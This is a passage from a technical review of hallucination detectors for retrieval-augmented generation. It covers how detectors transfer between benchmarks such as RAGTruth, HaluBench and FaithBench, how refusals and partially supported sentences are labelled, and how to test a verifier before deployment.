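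### How a learned ranking can reverse

The score of 0.218 on RAGTruth is much worse than guessing. Reversing the detector's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.782, slightly higher than the 0.771 that a fuller version of RAGScope reached on the same answers after training on RAGTruth. The features clearly distinguished supported answers from unsupported ones, but the regression had learned to use them in the wrong direction.

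Answer length alone can't explain this, because hallucinated answers are longer in both HaluEval and RAGTruth. The share of missing words also differs in the expected direction in both datasets. Some other feature, or combination of features, must relate to hallucination differently in the two datasets.

One candidate is the overlap between answer and context, measured as the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Here is an invented example in which every context has 100 distinct words.

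| Answer | Distinct words | Found in the context | Share missing | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval style, correct name | 1 | 1 | 0% | 1/100 = 0.01 |
| HaluEval style, hallucinated sentence | 10 | 7 | 30% | 7/103 = 0.07 |
| RAGTruth style, supported paragraph | 30 | 27 | 10% | 27/103 = 0.26 |
| RAGTruth style, hallucinated paragraph | 30 | 20 | 33% | 20/110 = 0.18 |

In the first pair, the hallucinated answer has more overlap because it is longer. In the second pair, the answers are equally long and the hallucinated one has less overlap. A regression trained on answers like the first pair could learn to associate high overlap with hallucination, and it would then rank the second pair backwards. The share of missing words is higher for the hallucinated answer in both pairs, so a score based on that share alone would also rank the second pair correctly.

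When Liu and colleagues held out RAGTruth, HaluEval supplied 10,000 of the 14,000 training answers, so its peculiarities strongly influenced the weights. They don't report the weights, so it isn't clear which features caused the reversal.

The failure on HaluEval may have a different cause. With HaluEval held out, the training data included RAGTruth, where answers tend to be long and 82% are supported. The regression could have learned that long answers are safe, the opposite of the pattern in HaluEval.

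### Guessing from the type of task

RAGTruth combines three tasks with very different rates of hallucination. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) showed that a detector can score respectably just by recognising the task. The paper's rule flags every description of a business and passes every summary and every answer to a question.

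Their published figures imply that the test set has 450 answers by the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, 150 for each task. Of these, 123 descriptions, 52 answers to questions and 51 summaries are hallucinated. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 27 of 224 supported ones. For a detector that gives only two scores, the AUROC is the average of recall and one minus the false positive rate:

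AUROC = (123/226 + 1 − 27/224) / 2 = 0.712

The two versions of ReDeEP, the detector that looks for heavy reliance on knowledge from training, scored 0.733 and 0.746 on the same data. Two detectors trained on the model's internal activations, SEP and SAPLMA, scored 0.714 and 0.704.

ReDeEP's results on single tasks were much worse. The first version had an AUROC of 0.636 on question answering, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on business descriptions. The overall figure can be higher than all three because AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every supported one, and in 73% of those pairs here, the two answers come from different tasks. RAGScope's fuller version shows the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.798 on RAGTruth as a whole and between 0.663 and 0.771 on the separate tasks.

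Dubanowska and colleagues also found that a simple classifier identified from Llama's activations, with no errors, whether the model was describing a business. Any detector that reads the model's internal state could therefore use information about the task, though this doesn't prove that ReDeEP relies on it.

A detector that relies on the type of task should fail on a dataset with only one task type. Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. All five had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55. One of them, a logistic regression on the activations, fell from 0.795 on RAGTruth to 0.514 on the SQuAD questions.

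ReDeEP isn't trained on labels in the usual way, but its users tune its settings on a particular dataset. Using Llama 3 8B, Dubanowska and colleagues swapped the settings for RAGTruth with those for Dolly, another set of answers with human labels. With the swapped settings, ReDeEP's AUROC fell only from 0.754 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, but from 0.622 to 0.501 on Dolly.

### Attention-based detectors on HaluBench

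Volodichev and colleagues ran a similar test with six detectors that use Qwen3-8B's attention weights as the model processes an existing answer. They first removed most of the HaluEval answers from HaluBench so that an answer's length no longer predicted its label. This left 6,008 answers in HaluBench.

RAUQ needs no labels. For the other detectors, Volodichev and colleagues used about 150 labelled answers from one source to choose a single setting, such as which layer of the model to read. They then tested each detector on all six sources. The averages below come from their published results.

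| Detector | What the labels determine | Same source | Other five sources | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAUQ | Nothing | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| INTRYGUE | Number of attention heads | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Sink rate (one part of INTRYGUE) | Number of attention heads | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| LLM-Check | Layer | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.05 |
| TOHA | Attention heads | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| Lookback Lens (modified) | Up to 10 attention heads | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.15 |

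Lookback Lens, which flags text that draws little on the context, on average lost all of its ability to detect unsupported answers when moved to another dataset. Its result depended heavily on which attention heads it used. On RAGTruth, it scored 0.88 with heads chosen on that dataset, 0.31 with heads chosen on COVID-QA, and 0.36 with heads chosen on all six sources together.

RAUQ and INTRYGUE lost almost nothing in transfer, but that doesn't make them reliable. INTRYGUE scored between 0.82 and 0.89 on RAGTruth and between 0.38 and 0.41 on DROP, whichever source its setting came from. Labels from DROP itself didn't improve its DROP scores, so transfer doesn't explain why they were low. The labels determine how many heads INTRYGUE uses, but they can't change whether a high score means an answer is unsafe or safe. On FinanceBench, no detector scored above 0.53.

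Each source has only 138 to 166 test answers, so single results are imprecise, with 95% intervals of typically about ±0.09 and at most ±0.12. INTRYGUE's 0.41 on DROP could therefore be no worse than guessing, but Lookback Lens's 0.31 on RAGTruth is too low to be explained by guessing. The intervals somewhat understate the uncertainty because they treat answers that share a context as independent. The small differences between LLM-Check and TOHA are very weak evidence that either is better.

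### Detectors that carried over

RAGLens, which reads a model's activations through a sparse autoencoder, did much better than the detectors that Dubanowska and colleagues tested. Xiong and colleagues trained it on one of RAGTruth, TofuEval and AggreFact (a collection of summaries with human labels) and tested it on the other two. The AUROCs below are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
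|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

RAGLens trained on RAGTruth did almost as well on the other two datasets as when it was trained on them directly. But training on AggreFact barely helped it on RAGTruth, where it scored 0.47 with the larger Llama 2.

Xiong and colleagues think RAGTruth is better training data because it covers several tasks. The results for AggreFact fit this explanation, but TofuEval also has only one task and seems to transfer well to RAGTruth. However, by the calculation above, guessing from the type of task would score about 0.72 on RAGTruth's full test set, so some of that 0.77 may only reflect differences between tasks. The results on AggreFact and TofuEval are more convincing because each has only one task, so guessing from the type of task wouldn't help.

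Some detectors need no training on the target data. Volodichev and colleagues compared three of them with their own detector, which they trained separately on each dataset using the attention and internal activations of a 4-billion-parameter model. The figures are AUROCs, and those for HaluBench use the version without the length clue.

| Detector | RAGTruth question answering | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
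|---|---|---|---|
| Their detector, trained on each dataset | 0.875 | 0.877 | 0.820 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.881 | 0.822 | 0.751 |
| HHEM | 0.852 | 0.703 | 0.726 |
| Qwen3.5-9B as a judge | 0.909 | 0.859 | 0.786 |

MiniCheck matched the trained detector on RAGTruth and was at most 0.07 behind it on the other two datasets. The judge did better than MiniCheck. HHEM did considerably worse on HaluBench and TRIVIA+ than on RAGTruth, which Tamber and colleagues say was part of its training data.

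In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) report another success, with a detector that removes influential words from the question. In one example, a model has to identify which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. and was not associated with the All-Stars. Both recorded for Warner Bros., but Clapton was associated with the All-Stars, so the answer is Stewart. The model picks Clapton, perhaps because it associates Warner Bros. more strongly with him.

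If the answer was wrong for that reason, removing "Warner Bros. Records" should make the model switch to Stewart. If the answer was right, removing the most influential phrase tends to leave the model undecided. Tong and colleagues trained a classifier on these effects using questions about scientists, then tested it unchanged on questions about athletes, musicians and buildings. Its AUROC was 0.931, compared with 0.612 for SAPLMA in the same test.

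The classifier had scored only 0.794 on the full set of questions about scientists, and 0.910 on those where the model had been shown to recall the relevant facts. The new questions must therefore have been easier in some way, so the result doesn't show how much the detector's performance drops when the dataset changes. The result also may not apply to RAG, because the labels mark whether an answer is correct, not whether retrieved passages support it.

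### Repairing the loss with a second dataset

In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained HaluCheck, a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, on HaluEval and the medical question set MedHallu. They also trained versions on each dataset alone. The table gives their accuracy.

| Training data | MedHallu | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 73.2% |
| MedHallu only | 78.4% | 59.3% |
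| HaluEval only | 64.4% | 79.3% |
| Both | 78.2% | 76.7% |

Training on MedHallu alone made the model 14 points worse on HaluEval than it was before any training, while training on HaluEval alone helped somewhat on MedHallu. The version trained on both datasets did well on both, but it had seen examples of each, so this isn't evidence that it would do well on a third dataset.

The gain on HaluEval is also smaller than the abstract suggests. Pandit and colleagues report two F1 scores for the final version on HaluEval, 0.753 and 0.733. If half the answers are hallucinated, only 0.733 is consistent with the published precision and accuracy. The untrained model scored 0.726, so the gain would be 0.007.

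Accuracy rose on three HaluBench sources that HaluCheck hadn't trained on: from 52.5% to 57.3% on DROP, from 56.1% to 62.5% on COVID-QA and from 55.2% to 57.7% on PubMedQA. These gains are modest, given that guessing scores 50%, and the one on PubMedQA could easily be due to chance. PubMedQA should have been the easiest of the three, since the names of MedHallu's splits suggest that MedHallu's questions also come from PubMedQA.

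### Do entailment models transfer best?

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six detection methods in three domains and concludes that natural language inference generalises best across those domains. The comparison uses only 24 questions, eight from each domain, answered by four models, which is far too little evidence to rely on.

With so few answers, luck can produce extreme results. If four of eight answers are hallucinated, random scores will rank those four above the other four once in 70 attempts on average, and HalluScan has 72 combinations of method, model and domain. One of its perfect scores came from a method with an average AUROC of 0.56.

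Cherif's transfer test was also narrower than the conclusion suggests, because it applied a threshold chosen in one domain to another without retraining any detector. Cherif says inference models had the smallest gap, but published F1 scores only for all methods combined.

MiniCheck's results on three datasets are better evidence that a model trained to check support can work on unfamiliar text. But they don't extend to every entailment model, and how much of the context a detector receives can matter more than its type. *RAGScope* reports an AUROC of only 0.560 for a small inference model on all of RAGTruth. The model received just three sentences of the context, chosen for their word overlap with the answer, so it may often have missed the evidence. In the same comparison, HHEM scored 0.655 with contexts cut to 512 tokens, far below the 0.852 that Volodichev and colleagues measured for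 it on the question-answering task.

### Four differences between datasets

Datasets can differ in their topic and text, how their errors arose, the rule for labelling answers and the share of unsupported answers. RAGScope's test on RAGTruth changed all four at once. The comparisons in the table change fewer.

| Comparison | Topic and text | Origin of errors | Label rule | Share unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
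| RAGScope, held-out RAGTruth | Different | Different | Different | Different |
| Attention detectors, moved between HaluBench's four edited sources | Different | Same | Same | Same |
| RAGLens, moved between RAGTruth's tasks | Different | Same | Same | Different |
| Tong and colleagues, scientists to other subjects | Different subjects, same format | Same | Same | May differ |
| HaluCheck, trained on two kinds of wrong answer | Same | Different | Same | Same |
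| TRIVIA+, scored with human labels and a judge's labels | Same | Same | Different | Different |

HaluBench's four edited sources differ mainly in their text. Lookback Lens averaged 0.57 on the source used to choose its heads and 0.46 on the other three, so new text alone may be enough to make a detector fail. This is weak evidence, however, because Lookback Lens barely worked even on the first source.

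RAGLens scored between 0.82 and 0.88 when tested on the same RAGTruth task it was trained on. A version trained on summaries scored 0.83 on question answering, no worse than on summaries, but only 0.64 on business descriptions. A version trained on business descriptions scored 0.54 on summaries. The business descriptions come from structured data, while the other two tasks use ordinary prose. Together with Tong and colleagues' good result on new subjects, this suggests that changing the form of the text harms detection more than changing its subject.

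Dubanowska and colleagues ran the same test and found almost no transfer between tasks. But their logistic regression had AUROCs of only 0.56 to 0.60 on the tasks it was trained on, so its performance on other tasks could drop only slightly before reaching chance (0.5).

Pandit and colleagues trained one version of their model on wrong answers that a language model gave by mistake and another on carefully crafted hallucinations. On MedHallu, which contains crafted hallucinations, the first version was right 71.7% of the time and the second 78.2%. The untrained model was right 56.6% of the time, so training on natural mistakes gave most of the improvement that training on crafted ones did. The crafted examples had also been filtered for difficulty, which may explain some of the remaining gap.

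Training a detector on a benchmark of crafted errors and then using it to check real answers requires transfer in the other direction. Lynx lost accuracy on RAGTruth after training mostly on edited answers, which suggests that this transfer may be poor, but no study covered here has tested it with the same questions and the same label rule.

Relabelling a dataset under a different rule can raise one detector's accuracy and lower another's, even if both detectors' verdicts stay the same. Chen and colleagues' two sets of labels for TRIVIA+ show this effect.

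Different labelling rules don't explain all the variation in detectors' performance between datasets. For OpenHalDet, Li and colleagues used a single procedure to label answers from 17 datasets, but performance still varied with the type of task and the model that wrote the answers.

If two datasets have different shares of unsupported answers, a detector's precision, its F1 and the number of unsupported answers it misses will change. The difference in share can't change AUROC on its own, unless the test combines groups with different shares, as RAGTruth does with its three tasks.

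### Why a good ranking can need a new threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose answers about a new set of documents are longer, and this multiplies a detector's odds of "unsupported" by five for every answer. The order stays the same, so AUROC does not change, but a threshold of 0.5 now flags too many answers.

| | Old documents | New documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of unsupported answers | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.30 | 0.98, 0.95, 0.88, 0.68 |
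| Scores of supported answers | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.77, 0.56, 0.56, 0.36 |
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Unsupported answers caught at 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| False alarms at 0.5 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Raising the threshold to 0.83 restores the original verdicts. No threshold can fix a reversed ranking like RAGScope's on RAGTruth, where unsupported answers tend to get the lowest scores.

Even if a detector's scores for supported and unsupported answers are distributed the same way in a new dataset, a change in the share of unsupported answers changes how often its flags are right and how many unsupported answers are among those it passes. Suppose a detector catches 80% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 20% of supported ones. If half the answers are unsupported, 80% of its flags are right and 20% of the answers it passes are unsupported. If only 18% are unsupported, as in the RAGTruth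 portion of HaluBench, the AUROC is the same, but 47% of its flags are right and about 5% of the answers it passes are unsupported.

To measure the effect on real answers, Liu and colleagues used the fuller version of RAGScope to accept the half of the answers with the lowest risk scores in each RAGTruth task.

| Task | AUROC | Unsupported, all answers | Unsupported, accepted half |
|---|---|---|---|
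| Question answering | 0.771 | 17.8% | 6.7% |
| Summaries | 0.682 | 22.7% | 13.6% |
| Business descriptions | 0.663 | 64.3% | 53.6% |

The AUROCs for summaries and business descriptions are almost the same, but the accepted descriptions were unsupported about four times as often as the accepted summaries. A better detector could have removed only part of this difference, because 64.3% of the descriptions were unsupported. Even with a perfect ranking, 28.6% of the accepted half would be unsupported.

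## What does a safe/unsafe label leave out?

The share of answers accepted by RAGScope that were unsupported doesn't show whether those answers contradicted their source or added to it, or how serious the errors were. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, point out that two-way labels don't distinguish between a contradiction, an unsupported addition, a swapped name and an invalid inference. Such labels also leave no obvious place for text that makes no claim about the subject, such as a refusal or a greeting.

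### Contradiction and absence

Answers B and D about the Forth Bridge both count as unsafe, but they need different repairs. Passage 1 has the right year for Answer B, so the model could correct the date by rereading it. Rereading wouldn't help with the claim about the Prince of Wales in Answer D, so the system would have to search for another source or delete the claim. If it deleted every faulty claim, Answer B would lose the date that the user asked for.

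A working system can produce many kinds of error at once. *K-FinHallu* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a field test of a Korean financial chatbot. Reviewers flagged 960 of the chatbot's 2,265 answers for errors of any kind. Experts then closely inspected 434 of the flagged answers and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The repairs in the last column below are suggestions and aren't part of the study.

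| Fault | Answers | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Adds claims that the documents don't contain | 82 | Delete the claim or find a source |
| Answers although the retrieved documents lack the answer | 65 | Search again or refuse |
| Contradicts the documents or an earlier reply | 45 | Correct the answer from the documents |
| Answers a different question | 21 | Reread the question |
| Refuses although the documents contain the answer | 11 | Answer |

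The total would still be 224 unsafe answers if every one contradicted the retrieved text, but the developers would then have little reason to work on the search.

Detectors can often identify the type of error once they have found one. The K-FinHallu benchmark includes 404 hallucinated replies, which Cho and colleagues made by altering correct replies or the passages behind them. GPT-5 missed 73 of them. Of the 331 it caught, it assigned 283 (85%) to the correct one of five types. When classifying these, its most common mistake was labelling a contradiction as an absence. Naturally occurring errors may be harder to classify, as RT4CHART's trouble with contradictions suggests.

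### Supported answers to the wrong question

If someone asks when the Forth Bridge opened, the reply "It carries a railway across the Firth of Forth" follows from Passage 1 but doesn't answer the question. A detector that checks only for support should pass it. HaluBench's definition also allows an answer that accurately repeats an irrelevant passage.

Cho and colleagues count irrelevant replies as hallucinations. In one of their examples, the user asks when the monitoring of preparations for a new regulation will begin, and the reply instead gives the date the regulation takes effect, which is in the same timeline. GPT-5 caught 82% of the irrelevant replies written by GPT-4o but only 41% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o's replies tended to drift off topic, while Gemini's tended to give nearby facts, like the date in this example.

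A second check can separate relevance from support. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) uses language models to judge first whether a response is grounded in a document, and then whether it properly addresses the user's request. Grounded responses that fail the second check count as inaccurate in the final score. A separate score, calculated before that adjustment, shows how much of the loss comes from unsupported claims.

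### Refusals

Suppose a user asks who performed the opening ceremony and the model replies, "The passages don't include that information." This is the best possible reply based on the two passages alone. But it is a claim about the passages rather than the bridge, and no single sentence in them supports it.

Researchers handle such replies differently. RAGTruth's annotators would normally leave them unmarked, they would probably count as INSUFFICIENT under SURE-RAG's definitions, and OpenHalDet excludes them from its scores. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of legal research tools, has a separate "Not Applicable" code for refusals and unhelpful responses that state no facts. A judge's prompt in *RankJudge* (2026) instructs the model to skip claims that something isn't mentioned, unless the context directly contradicts them.

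Hedged guesses are also hard to label as safe or unsafe. The guidelines in *Halluscoring 2026* (2026) classify a wrong answer that comes with an "I don't know" as an error but not a hallucination.

Whether a refusal is right depends on the passages. If a third passage named the Prince of Wales, the refusal "The passages don't say" would be wrong. Cho and colleagues designed K-FinHallu partly to test this distinction. GPT-4o wrote both the user's and the assistant's turns in 202 conversations of four to eight turns, based on Korean financial documents, with ten retrieved passages per turn. The researchers created wrong refusals by replacing a good reply with a refusal and keeping the passages, and answers without evidence by keeping the reply and replacing the passages with similar ones that lacked the answer.

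Detectors then sorted 808 replies into four classes. The table gives the share of each class that they identified correctly. "Hallucinated answers" includes answers without evidence.

| Detector | Faithful answers | Hallucinated answers | Wrong refusals | Justified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 68% | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 64% | 10% | 65% |
| GPT-5 | 97% | 81% | 90% | 35% |
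| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 82% | 77% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned with explanations | 97% | 86% | 65% | 85% |

The published rates imply that the test had 52 justified refusals and 52 unjustified ones. Llama appears to have judged nearly every refusal justified, while GPT-5 tended to judge them unjustified. GPT-5 got 65 of the 104 refusals right, and a program that always gave the same verdict would get 52. The fine-tuned model got 78, but its training examples came from the same process as the test examples.

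GPT-5 was 83% accurate in the two-class version of the test, a score that doesn't reflect this weakness. A company that used GPT-5 to block unsafe replies might block many replies that honestly say the documents don't contain the answer.

Merging refusals with other errors can also reverse a comparison between two models. Cho and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 404 new replies. They found refusals by keyword search and labeled the rest with GPT-5-mini.

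| Error | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal | 186 | 3 |
| Answer without evidence | 14 | 44 |
| Contradiction, unsupported addition or irrelevant reply | 14 | 21 |
| Total | 214 | 68 |

GPT-4o made three times as many errors as Gemini when refusals are counted, but fewer when they are excluded (28 against 65). Which model is better depends on whether a missing answer or an unfounded one does more harm.

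### Sentences with nothing to check

Chatbots also write sentences that contain nothing to verify, such as "Sure, I can help with that." In *Two-tiered Encoder-based Hallucination Detection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Wild*, Zimmerman, Tredup and colleagues (2024) labelled replies to customers of a bank, a credit union, a telecoms provider and a cryptocurrency software company. Their counts add up to 1,575 labelled sentences, of which 292 were supported, 473 were unsupported and 810 had nothing to verify.

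More than half of the sentences therefore fit neither class. If researchers leave these out, 62% of the rest are unsupported. Counting them as supported lowers the share to 30%, and counting them as unsupported, because no document backs them up, raises it to 81%.

Zimmerman and colleagues' detector, RAGHalu, deals with these sentences in a separate first step. One small DeBERTa model decides whether a sentence makes a claim that someone could check, and a second judges only the sentences that do. In their example, a customer wants a car loan, and the company's article mentions a typical mortgage rate of 5.5%. The reply has three sentences:

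- "Sure I can help with that" has nothing to check, so the first model should filter it out.
- The next sentence offers car loans from 5.5%, which is unsupported because the article gives that rate for mortgages.
- The last sentence directs the customer to the company's website, which the article supports.

The two-step system had an average F1 of 0.85 on unsupported sentences, compared with 0.79 for a single model that chose among all three labels. The single model did worse mainly because it confused small talk with unsupported claims.

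The first step also makes mistakes. The second model scored 0.93 when given only sentences that contained claims, so errors in the first step seem to have lowered the overall score by about 0.08. If the first model mistakes an unsupported claim for small talk, nothing checks that claim afterwards. RAGHalu was also trained partly on conversations from the same four companies, so these scores don't show how well it would work elsewhere.

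### Severity and partial support

RAGHalu often missed errors in sentences that were mostly right. One sentence described Freddie Frith as an English motorcycle racer who competed in the Isle of Man TT and gave his dates as 1917–1994. The source supported the racing career but gave his dates as 1909–1988. If the only labels are safe and unsafe, this sentence falls in the same class as an entirely invented biography.

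TREC, a long-running series of search technology evaluations, grades the support for RAG systems' answers as full, partial or none. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports human grades for 6,742 pairs of an answer sentence and the first passage it cited. The judges found full support in 41% of the pairs, partial support in 25% and none in 35%. With only two classes, the unsupported share would be 35% if partial support counted as supported and 59% if it didn't.

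FaithBench grades the faults in a summary instead of just labelling it safe or unsafe. Bao and colleagues collected 750 summaries, one from each of ten models for each of 75 passages, and had two or three people mark the faults in each summary. A fault is "benign" if a reader would accept it, "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it is a hallucination, and "unwanted" if it is clearly bad. Each summary takes the worst grade any annotator gave to any part of it. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for each model.

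| Worst fault in the summary | Summaries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None ("consistent") | 175 | 23% |
| Benign | 74 | 10% |
| Questionable | 77 | 10% |
| Unwanted | 424 | 57% |

The errors are this common because Bao and colleagues chose passages whose summaries existing detectors had disagreed about. About a fifth of the summaries have one of the middle grades, and how the models rank depends on whether those summaries are labeled safe or unsafe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of ten models if only unwanted faults count, but drops to seventh if benign ones count too.

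To score detectors, Bao and colleagues merged the grades into two classes, counting questionable and unwanted faults as hallucinated. The best detector, RAGAS with GPT-4o, had a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. Vectara's open version of HHEM had 52.0%, barely better than guessing.

Most of the missed hallucinations were unwanted ones, but 424 of the 501 summaries on the hallucinated side had unwanted faults. A detector that missed unwanted and questionable faults at the same rate would also miss mostly unwanted ones, so the result doesn't show that detectors find serious faults harder to spot than questionable ones.

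*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that FaithBench's middle grades are too subjective to apply consistently. Its own benchmark, VeriGray, has an "Out-Dependent" class for sentences that follow from the document only when combined with outside knowledge.

In one example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected six green jackets, and the summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, while other people would need to look up what a green jacket signifies. To use this label, annotators had to cite a reliable web page that supplied the missing fact.

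The class covers about 9% of VeriGray's 2,044 sentences, and it would also cover the mention of the Prince of Wales in Answer D. Language models missed most of these sentences, even with the definition in their prompt, and usually classed them as supported. A judge with only two labels would therefore probably pass many additions that a strict support test should fail.

### The length of the answer

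The usual rule that one bad sentence fails the whole answer penalises long answers. If each sentence has a probability *e* of being unsupported and errors are independent, an answer with *n* sentences fails with probability

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

At an error rate of 3% per sentence, this gives:

| Sentences in the answer | Answers that fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 46% |

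An error rate of 3% is realistic. Ding and colleagues classed 3% of the sentences in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries as contradicted or fabricated, 6% in GPT-5's and 32% in Qwen3-8B's.

They also found little sign that an unfaithful sentence makes the next one more likely to be unfaithful, so it is reasonable to treat sentence errors in these summaries as independent. That assumption may fail in question answering, where one bad search can make a whole answer wrong. In the extreme case where all the sentences of an answer are right or wrong together, 3% of answers fail whatever their length.

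The effect can be large when systems write answers of different lengths. One system in the TREC evaluation averaged 3.8 sentences per answer and another averaged 18. If each sentence had a 3% chance of error and every answer had its system's average length, about 11% of the first system's answers would fail and 42% of the second's. A developer could therefore improve the score just by making answers shorter.

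*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (2021) averages the labels of a summary's sentences into a score from 0 to 1. *TRUE* uses the same annotations but passes a summary only if every sentence is consistent with the source. A summary with one false sentence in ten scores 0.9 by the first method and fails by the second. The average is better for comparing models that write at different lengths, because a longer summary has more chances to fail the second test. But a high average doesn't help someone who acts on the one false sentence.

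### Kinds of support

The "safe" class also includes answers that use their source in different ways. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial systems a report that put a fictional company's total revenue for the quarter at $847.2 million, then asked for its revenue that quarter. One system repeated the figure alone, and another quoted it with the words around it. A third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth paraphrased the sentence and dropped the word "total", which assumes that the user meant total revenue.

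All four answers would normally pass a support test, but a careful reader might want to check the fourth. A safe/unsafe label leaves out more when the question calls for judgment. If the user asks whether the company is doing well, the system has to decide what counts as doing well, and the report may not settle that.

Sarkar and colleagues propose replacing the two-way label with several that describe how a statement relates to its source, such as direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, and support that depends on an extra assumption. For the Forth Bridge, "March 1890" would be a quotation and "in the nineteenth century" would be a deduction. An interface could show these relations so readers know which statements to check first.

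This idea has not been tested with readers. The workshop paper that proposes it includes a picture of a hypothetical interface, but does not yet settle the list of relations or measure whether annotators can apply it. Almost any inference rests on some unstated assumption, so the category for unstated assumptions could grow without limit, which the paper recognizes as a serious difficulty.

VeriGray already includes a simpler version of the distinction. Ding and colleagues separate sentences that closely restate the document (61% of the total) from those that follow from it less directly (13%).

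### The case for two classes

A program that decides whether to show an answer has to block it or release it, so even a detailed verdict must be reduced to two classes at that point. Two-way labels should also take less work to collect, because annotators who find a fault don't have to classify it. People may apply them more consistently, too.

The table compares agreement under coarse and fine labeling schemes. The studies use slightly different measures, all on the same scale as Fleiss's kappa. The TREC figures are Cohen's kappas between the human judges and GPT-4o, calculated from the percentages that Thakur and colleagues published.

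| Study | Task | Two classes | Finer classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluTruthQA-4K* | Factual errors in Arabic answers | 0.92 | 0.86 for broad types, 0.80 for narrow ones |
| *HIVE* | Correctness of 120 answers | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| FaithBench | Faults in summaries | 0.75, clear cases only | 0.68 and 0.58 |
| TREC | Support from a cited passage | 0.47 or 0.37 | 0.33 |
| RAGHalu | Customer-service replies | – | 0.79 |
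| TofuEval | Errors in dialogue summaries | 0.42 and 0.34 | – |

In all four studies that allow a comparison, annotators agreed less when the classes were finer. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026) attributes its drop to categories that require more detailed judgment, such as telling an unsupported claim from a wrong citation. In *HIVE* (2026), agreement fell even more for automatic labels than for human ones. The automatic labels matched the final human labels for 92.5% of answers on correctness but only 78.3% on the type of hallucination.

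The TREC figures are the most relevant to RAG. With three grades, the humans and GPT-4o agreed on 56% of pairs. Merging partial support with no support raises agreement to 74% and kappa from 0.33 to 0.47. Merging partial with full support raises agreement to 75%, but kappa reaches only 0.37 because more of that agreement could be due to chance. The stricter two-way rule therefore produces more consistent labels in this data.

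FaithBench's agreement score of 0.75 overstates how consistently annotators would apply two classes, because it covers only summaries graded "consistent" or "unwanted". A real two-way scheme would also have to classify the borderline summaries. It is unclear how much agreement would drop with those included. The published paper reports 0.68 for three classes, but in an earlier version Bao and colleagues described nearly the same calculation as a two-way one.

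The number of classes seems to affect agreement less than the material and the instructions do. Within a study, adding classes lowered agreement by 0.04 to 0.17, whereas agreement on two classes ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across studies. *TofuEval* (2024) had the lowest two-class figures, and its developers had to review the annotations to remove false alarms. Zimmerman and colleagues reached an agreement of 0.79 with three classes, including one for sentences with nothing to check.

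Agreement between annotators is a good reason to report results as safe/unsafe, but a weak reason to collect only those labels. If two annotators agree that a sentence is unsupported but disagree about whether it contradicts the source, merging contradictions with other unsupported sentences removes the disagreement. Separating them again later requires rereading the text.

Finer verdicts can help even when the only choice is to block or release an answer, because they let an operator decide how cautious to be. Ding and colleagues had GPT-5 place each sentence in one of VeriGray's classes, using web pages the annotators had collected. With a strict enough cut-off, GPT-5 could accept more than 60% of the sentences, of which fewer than 4% were hallucinated. The web pages probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

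How many labels are useful depends on what the system can do with them. If it can only show or withhold an answer, finer labels mainly help to set the cut-off and diagnose errors later. A system that can also search again or edit its answer needs to distinguish a contradiction from a missing source, or it will often make the wrong repair.

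## How should a verifier be tested before it is used on new documents?

Benchmark scores can help narrow the choice of verifier, but the final test has to use answers from the system that the verifier will check. The eight steps below build on the checklist for such tests in *RAGScope* and on results from other studies.

### 1. Write down the criterion

The criterion should specify in advance how to label true additions (such as the Prince of Wales in Answer D), refusals, rounded figures and sentences with nothing to check. These choices can greatly change the measured error rate. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems on questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. For one system that used GPT-5, 36.2% of the answers about data protection had at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The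 rate was 5.3% when only contradictions counted.

The exact size of the gap is doubtful because, in 5 of the 16 combinations of system and legal text, the rate for contradictions alone is higher than the rate for both kinds of error combined. That would be impossible if both rates came from the same labels.

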